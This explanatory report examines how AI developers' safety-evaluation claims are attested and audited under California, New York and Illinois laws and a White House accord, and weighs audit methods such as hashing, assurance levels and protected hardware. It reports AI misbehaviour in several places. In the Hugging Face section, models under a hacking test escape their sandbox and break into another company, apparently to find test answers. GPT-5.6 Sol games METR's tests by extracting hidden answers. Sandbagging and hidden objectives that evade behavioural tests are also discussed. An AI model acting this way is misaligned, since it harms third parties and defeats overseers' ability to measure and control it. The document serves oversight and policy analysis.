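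For false certifications, the main limitation is what the laws cover. The False Claims Act applies when someone lies to obtain government money or to avoid paying the government. In 2022 a federal appeals court let a Vermont telephone company proceed with such a suit against two bidders backed by DISH. The company accused them of concealing DISH's control to claim $3.3 billion in discounts meant for small businesses. But a firm that falsely certifies that it built a microwave link may have gained only the use of a frequency, not government money, so an engineer who reports it would probably earn no reward. Some laws, such as California's law on frontier AI developers, protect employees who report but don't pay them. That makes reporting less risky, but the employee still has little to gain.

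## What AI developers must attest, and what outsiders have caught

An AI developer's statement that it has tested a new model for dangerous capabilities resembles a licensee's claim to have built a network. The developer knows whether this is true, but few others can check. Such statements were voluntary until January 2026, when California began requiring them from the largest companies and penalising misleading statements. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

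### Publication instead of a signature

California's law, SB 53, applies mainly to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what precautions it takes. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

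When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can include all this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of any risk assessments for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

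SB 53 does not require anyone to sign these documents or certify that the company completed its safety evaluations, whereas an engineer had to certify each carrier's 4G coverage map. The law also lets each company choose which evaluations to run. The published report still works as an attestation, because the state can penalise the company for a misleading one. But because nobody has to sign the report, no particular person has to answer for having checked it.

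New York's RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that aligned the two laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a disclosure statement that looks more like a licence application. A large developer must file it with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but need not mention safety. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably introduce a signed certification later.

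The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will help outsiders notice who is missing. Outsiders may still struggle to tell whether a missing company had to file, because companies do not always reveal how much computing power they used. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers when it recommends changes to the definitions each year.

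The European Union has comparable rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the Californian and New York laws, as rules that generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also take on obligations similar to those of the two states, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

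The three state laws and the accord compare as follows:

| | Statement about evaluations | Who checks it | What starts a check | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, and a summary of risk assessments and results with each new model | No routine examiner; the Attorney General can sue | Nothing scheduled; a complaint, an incident or an employee's report may prompt one | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
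| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a filed statement of identity and ownership | A new state office oversees the law; the Attorney General can sue | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, with the summaries in machine-readable form | An outside auditor hired by the developer; the Attorney General can sue | The calendar, since the audit is annual | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
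| White House accord | No duty to publish among its four commitments | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Each company decides | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

New York's maximum penalties were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment reduced them to bring the law closer to California's.

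### Auditors the developer chooses

Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

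The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Those duties include the ban on misleading statements about risk, so the audit covers whether what the company published is true, as well as whether it published anything. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, but none of the three laws explicitly requires a matching signature from the developer.

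The Illinois audit requirement raises the audit probability *p* to 1 for every large developer, but the audit sensitivity *d* may be much lower. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer can still replace the auditor the next year, and Illinois requires none of the changes that made auditors more truthful in the Gujarat experiment.

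Repeating an Illinois audit could also be difficult. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The state then receives a redacted copy of the report. But the report must explain the auditor's methods and list the information reviewed, and the developer must publish it, with redactions, within 30 days. Readers should therefore be able to tell if an auditor only read the developer's own paperwork.

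The White House accord also relies on auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that this monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess it, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' commitment to assess whether their controls are "operating as intended".

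A company could pass such an assessment with weak controls if it intended them to be weak. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Independent assessments could still help a board that wants to know about problems, but outsiders will learn little from them unless the company chooses to publish the results.

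### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their own frameworks. These bans extend beyond the documents the law requires, so a press release or an interview could break them. The law's financial penalty applies only to large developers, but other California laws may reach smaller ones. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, mentions the state's False Advertising Law in connection with published frameworks.

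The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This resembles the FCC's truthfulness rule. An executive who says, without asking anyone, that a model passed its safety tests may believe it, but the belief would probably not be reasonable. If the executive had read a careful internal report that contained a hidden error, the statement would probably be exempt.

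A large developer can be penalised separately for failing to follow its framework, with no good-faith exception under SB 53. Suppose a framework promises a biological weapons test before every release, and staff mistakenly run the test on an earlier version of a model. The company's statement that it completed the test might be excusable, but it would still have broken its framework. The state therefore has to prove only what the framework required and what the company did, not what anyone believed.

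Both can be hard to establish from published documents, because a company may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An outsider may be unable to verify a redacted claim, but an investigator with legal powers could later ask for the original.

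### What a penalty of $1 million deters

A company loses money on average by making a misleading statement if the chance of detection, multiplied by the fine and any other losses, exceeds what it gains. The fine under SB 53 is small for the companies it covers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

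Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue must delay a release by four weeks to finish its safety evaluations, and the delay would cost it 1% of its revenue during those weeks, or about $15.3 million. If it releases the model on schedule and falsely reports that the evaluations are complete, a single $1 million fine would leave it more than $14 million ahead, even if detection is certain. The Attorney General might find several violations, because SB 53 does not define how to count them. But if the chance of detection is 10%, it would take 154 violations at the maximum penalty for the expected fines to cancel out the gain.

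Other losses could matter much more. At a 10% chance of detection, the company in the example would be deterred if it expected exposure to cost it another $152 million or so in customers, staff or investment. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, and a 0.02% fall would equal about that much. It is uncertain whether a false statement would have this effect, since investors may care more about a successful model than about a missed test. But the calculation suggests that publicity is the main deterrent. SB 53 gives the state no equivalent of a licence to revoke.

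The law also lets a developer that does not want to follow its framework change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that openly lowers its standards may only attract criticism, whereas a radio licensee that admits missing its deadline loses its licence. A small penalty may therefore be enough to discourage lying, because companies have little to gain from a lie when they can weaken the promise instead, but it does much less to make them run demanding evaluations.

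Gallagher thinks this is already a problem. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary safety policy, with no binding precautions attached to its risk levels. An auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find that the company had complied. Gallagher therefore wants minimum standards that companies do not write themselves. Gallagher also reports the view of the policy analyst Dean Ball that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. Even if Ball is right, a truthful statement of compliance is worth little when the framework is weak.

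The 30-day period also makes it harder for outsiders to identify violations. A company could change its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new version four weeks later. Until then, anyone who compared the release with the old framework could mistake compliance for a violation.

### Employees who know what was tested

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped an evaluation or left out an alarming result. SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the law. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe what they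 reported.

The second ground is important for false attestations because an engineer who knows that her company published results for a test it never ran does not have to show that the model is dangerous. But if the company honestly reports that it ran only a weak test, and its framework promised nothing better, she has no violation to report and would have to rely on the first ground, which is harder to prove.

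The law protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not mention journalists or groups such as the Midas Project, so it may discourage employees from helping the outsiders most likely to publicise a false statement. Staff in other roles, such as a salesperson who sees a misleading document, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

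A developer may not retaliate against an employee for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award her lawyers' fees if she wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter, except for any director or officer accused in the report.

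Anonymity may be weak in practice, since only a few people may know the details of a given evaluation. Illinois copies most of the protections, but not the heavier burden of proof on the employer. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised summary of reports from these employees. A low number of reports will not by itself show that companies comply, so the summaries will be more useful if they describe what the reports were about and how many were justified.

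### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came from an outside group, the Midas Project, within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's risk levels and safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

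OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so did not need the safeguards.

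The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin.

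If the framework required the safeguards for every model with a high cyber rating, published documents are enough to show a violation, because OpenAI had published both the requirement and the rating. If OpenAI's reading is correct, there was a violation only if the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, so an outsider with only the published report could not settle the question.

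The Midas Project has a good point about timing, because even if OpenAI had always understood its framework this way, readers could not have known until the model came out. But the explanation in the safety report also helps OpenAI, because a company that openly explains its interpretation is less likely to have misled anyone than one that simply claims to have complied. Gallagher observes that the report's introduction referred to "activating associated safeguards", while page 29 acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. An investigator would have to consider whether someone who read only the introduction would have been misled.

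Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take its claim to court under that law. In February 2026 the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Confidentiality is normal at that stage, but SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding on such a complaint and does not require the office to explain its decision. The annual summary will cover employees' reports but not complaints from campaign groups.

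This means an official interpretation of an unclear rule, one of the most useful results of a complaint, may never become public. Other developers need that interpretation to know whether they can resolve an ambiguity in their own favour on the day of a release. As with EchoStar's network, the public could learn the accusation and the defence but not which was right.

### Comparing a release with a promise

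The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation and Free Press's discovery of BarrierFree's false coverage data both came from comparing public statements and noticing that they seemed inconsistent. This method requires few resources and no access to the model or the company's computers, but it penalises candour. If OpenAI had wrongly given the model a lower cyber rating, the Midas Project would have had no apparent contradiction to find.

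Companies have reason to choose lower ratings. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But an outsider who reads only the final rating cannot tell whether another company resisted the same pressure.

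Gallagher describes a case at Google in which the missing information was an evaluation. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised new evaluations when an update brought meaningful new capabilities. When asked where they were, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson then added that Google had run further evaluations and found no safety reason to hold back the release. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card.

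Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The sequence of events makes this plausible, but a higher score could also come from giving an existing model more time to reason. Google's statement that it completed additional evaluations could be true, but an outsider cannot confirm or refute it without a date, a description of the tests or their results. SB 53 requires a published summary for a new or substantially modified model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough.

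Numerical promises are easier to check. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. One result just below a limit proves nothing, but a regulator that saw many, as in Gujarat's pollution audits, would have reason to repeat the tests.

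These examples come from a group that looks for broken promises, so they cannot show how often companies keep their promises. They do show which problems a careful reader can find: an unmet numerical limit, a missing report, or a safeguard promised in one document but missing from another. The same reader could not detect an invented result, because it would look like a real one.

### Why silence is not a violation

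Outsiders sometimes go further and grade companies on their disclosures. Published promises are fairly easy to grade because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that regularly assesses nine leading AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain limits.

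Grading what a company did in private is much harder. Suppose eight of ten companies ran a particular safety evaluation and four of those eight published the result. A reviewer who gives credit only for public evidence would fail six companies, although four of them had run the evaluation. The grades would measure disclosure accurately but compliance poorly. They could also reward a company that published a weak evaluation over one that kept a thorough evaluation confidential for security reasons.

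There are still good reasons to give no credit for undisclosed work. A reviewer who accepted private assurances could not tell an honest company from a dishonest one, and low grades may encourage companies to publish more. But the reviewer should describe a zero as "no public evidence" instead of "did not comply". Where the law requires publication, a missing document can itself be a violation, whatever the company did in private. Outsiders can therefore infer more from the absence of a document that state law requires, but they remain almost as uncertain about everything else.

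A developer's silence about accidents also doesn't show that it had none. KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, but models could also have escaped at Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Counting disclosed incidents would make OpenAI and Anthropic look the most dangerous because they were the most open.

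### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered a failure that no one could have found by reading published documents. It detected an intruder in its systems and shut the attack down. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and said the attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days after the intrusion, OpenAI connected it to one of its own tests.

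KQED relays OpenAI's account of how this happened. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Their only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

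Hugging Face was much better placed to notice the attack than an ordinary member of the public. It had security staff, records of activity on its own machines, and a strong interest in stopping the attack whether or not anyone had broken a rule. But it could see only its own side of the incident. Establishing that the intruder was a set of models under evaluation required information from OpenAI. If the models had broken out of the sandbox and damaged nothing, there would have been no victim to raise the alarm.

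The breach did not by itself show that OpenAI had made a false statement. To establish that, someone would have to compare what went wrong with what the company had said about its controls, both in its public framework and in its confidential summaries of risk from internal use. California officials can read the summaries if OpenAI submitted them, but Hugging Face cannot. A breach detected by the injured party can give a regulator a very good reason to start an audit, but the regulator still has to carry it out.

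#### What SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this one. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
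- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported deaths or injuries at Hugging Face, or damage near $1 billion, so the first three do not seem to apply. It is less clear whether the fourth does. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED took this to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive their own developer, so the exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. OpenAI could still argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the incident did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

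An incident in which models escaped and attacked another company was thus not covered, or was covered at most by a disputed clause. New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define incidents in almost the same words, so the same question could arise there. The definitions mostly depend on how much harm a failure causes, but a harmless escape can be just as informative as a harmful one for checking a developer's claims about its controls.

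In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor their models during training and evaluation, to catch any that hacked into a computer or obtained confidential data. OpenAI also wanted tighter security rules at every stage of development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but said the safeguards might still be necessary.

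The effect on competitors would depend partly on whether the new duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Compulsory monitoring would help auditors mainly by producing records. If a developer had to log what its models did during an evaluation, and someone else could check that the logs were complete, the developer would find it harder to falsely claim that the evaluation had taken place or gone smoothly.

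## How an auditor could verify that a safety evaluation was completed

Logs are only part of what an auditor would need to check a statement about a safety evaluation. Suppose a developer signs this sentence: "We completed evaluation E on model M before its release, using method X, and obtained result R." It contains four claims:

- The company ran the test.
- It ran the test on the model that it released.
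- It finished before the release.
- It scored the test by the stated method and got R.

Readers will probably also assume that the testers tried hard enough to find out what the model can do, and that whoever approved the release considered the result. The sentence includes neither claim, so a company could sign it truthfully after a weak test that no manager knew about. A regulator that cares about both should require developers to certify them too, which gives the auditor six claims to check.

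### Evidence for the six claims

The main evidence that a test took place is its transcripts, the full record of what the model received and what it did in response. An AI developer could forge these more easily than a radio licensee could forge months of invoices, because its own model can write thousands of plausible transcripts. An auditor should compare them with records that the testing team does not control, such as a data centre's records of which chips ran which jobs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of tracking compute accounting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that an inspector could repeat part of a declared job on trusted chips and compare the results, but they list detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. They also had in mind projects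 that occupy thousands of chips for months. A single evaluation may use so little computing that an auditor could not tell from the records if it never ran.

Transcripts can also be genuine but incomplete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of them, investigated the breach at Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps.

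An auditor can check that the company tested the same model it released by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from each model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Matching hashes show that the weights are identical. A mismatch doesn't show that the models differ in any important way, because even a trivial change to the weights produces a different hash. Brundage and colleagues also propose statistical signatures, which an auditor could build by comparing how the two models respond to the same prompts. These tolerate trivial changes but might miss a small change that matters. Neither method covers the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which a company can change without changing the weights. For example, testing a model without internet access reveals little about how the same model behaves with a web browser.

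Dates in a company's own files are easy to alter. If the company gives the auditor a hash of its test records before the release, the auditor can later confirm that the records existed then and haven't changed since. The attestation should also define "release", because companies use models internally before they sell them. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. A company could finish a test the day before the public launch, months after the riskiest use had begun.

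Re-running the test is the best check on result R. Models rarely give exactly the same answers twice, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference matters. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 200 problems, the scores from two runs will fall within about nine percentage points of each other 95% of the time. But a re-run can't show that the developer ran the test when it claims to have. A developer could skip the test and guess R from an earlier model's score, and the re-run could still match that guess.

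Effort is harder to check. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that its safeguards made it refuse, or that the testers gave it poor instructions and too little time. Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor can repeat the test with better tools, on a version without safeguards, and see whether the score rises. Even if it doesn't, a more skilled tester might have succeeded. Method X may also be too weak. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. It would help if developers certified specific facts, such as the number of attempts per task and the tools the model had, because auditors can verify these more easily than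 a claim of "adequate effort".

The auditor would read checklists and minutes, then interview staff in several departments, to find out whether the company follows its written procedure for the release decision. Someone may have written the minutes with an auditor in mind, and staff may protect their employer. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well established, but say it is unclear how effective they are, because much depends on how well the people involved can lie.

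Interviews also work only if staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, an auditor would learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

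### How many evaluations to check

A developer may report dozens of evaluations for one model, too many for an auditor to repeat. Suppose it reports 40, four of which are false, and the auditor checks 10 at random. The auditor misses all four only if they are all among the 30 it leaves unchecked. The first has a 30 in 40 chance of being there, the second then has a 29 in 39 chance, and so on:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

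The auditor therefore finds at least one false evaluation about 70% of the time. With 20 checks, the chance rises to about 95%.

These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, the chances fall to about 42% and 69%. As with a licensee's claims, random checks can easily miss a single lie, so the auditor should always check the evaluations the company used to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If a random check exposes a false claim, the auditor should then check all the others.

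### Four levels of assurance

How many of the six claims an auditor can check depends mostly on what the company lets it see. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which requires more access than the last and leaves less to be taken on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of remote access to several versions of one system, some internal information, and the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
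| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; material misstatements; major undisclosed training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
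| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests and largely accept what the company says about the 40 evaluations. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations to confirm that it had conducted them as described, so this is the lowest level that really tests the attestation. An AAL-2 audit should catch a company that forgot a test or reported only its best results. But AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss almost every well-prepared lie.

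Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible "today". They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain and the cost estimates very uncertain. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they know the practical difficulties well but may benefit if demand for audits grows.

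The right level depends on the claim. AAL-2 could be enough for a regulator that only wants to know whether a company ran its standard tests. A regulator that has to rule out a secret second model would need AAL-3 or AAL-4, because an honest report about model M wouldn't show whether the company had another model it never mentioned.

### Running tests inside protected hardware

Hardware can prove some of the claims without anyone having to trust the developer's logs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens there. The hardware can sign statements with a secret key that nobody can extract. An audit takes five steps:

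1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The protected environment starts up from published software and signs a statement of which software it is running.
3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's secrets.
4. The environment runs the test and computes a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes this in a public log.

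Users can later send prompts to a model in another protected environment. That environment first checks the model's hash against the log, so users know their answers come from the model the auditor tested.

This would be good evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced R. If the log records a reliable date, it also shows that the test came before the release. The developer never sees the auditor's questions, so it cannot train the model on them. But the signature doesn't show that the questions were good, that anyone tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, or that managers looked at the result. If the company serves its customers from ordinary computers, the signature doesn't show that those customers are using the model that was tested.

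Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is far less capable than a frontier model. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The protected version produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. A hacking test that required a million tokens would therefore take more than six days instead of about an hour and a half.

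The paper reports that the protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics chip $0.12, a ratio of about 48. (Its introduction gives 21.7, which is the ratio for an unprotected processor.) According to the paper, protected graphics chips should reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but several such chips could not yet share one protected environment, which a very large model would require.

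Fitting the model into memory also required compressing it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. An attested result for a compressed copy could therefore understate what the released model can do, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

The scheme also moves trust from the developer to the hardware's supplier, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack protected environments. Running the same audit on hardware from several suppliers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried similar evaluations on protected Nvidia chips, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

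### One evaluation, three results

A genuine test on the right model can still produce a number that means very little. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's release. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

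The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and on others it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests METR used for scoring. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
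|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, but a developer could truthfully attest to any of them if it stated the scoring rule. Without stating the rule, it could pick 11.3 hours to make a model look safe or 270 to impress investors. Developers should therefore have to commit to a scoring rule before they run a test, although this would only have prevented manipulation of METR's result, not made it more informative. Auditors also need to see the model's work, because a protected environment that released only a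 final number would still have signed 270 hours if its code counted cheating as success.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an auditor would want to verify OpenAI's own figures separately.

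### What a passed test cannot rule out

Verifying all six claims would still not show that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) distinguishes claims that a test of behaviour can support from those it cannot. If a model writes working attack code during a test, it clearly has that ability. But a model with a hidden objective might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. It would then leave the same record as a model without one, so no amount of good behaviour can prove that a hidden objective is absent.

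Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify a law's safety claims and the access independent examiners can get. In a review of 21 laws and other policy documents, they placed California's SB 53 among those with a gap that current methods cannot close. This rating is open to challenge because SB 53 requires a developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement as well as description. The gap matters most when a company truthfully states that it ran its tests and readers treat the statement as proof of something the tests could not show.

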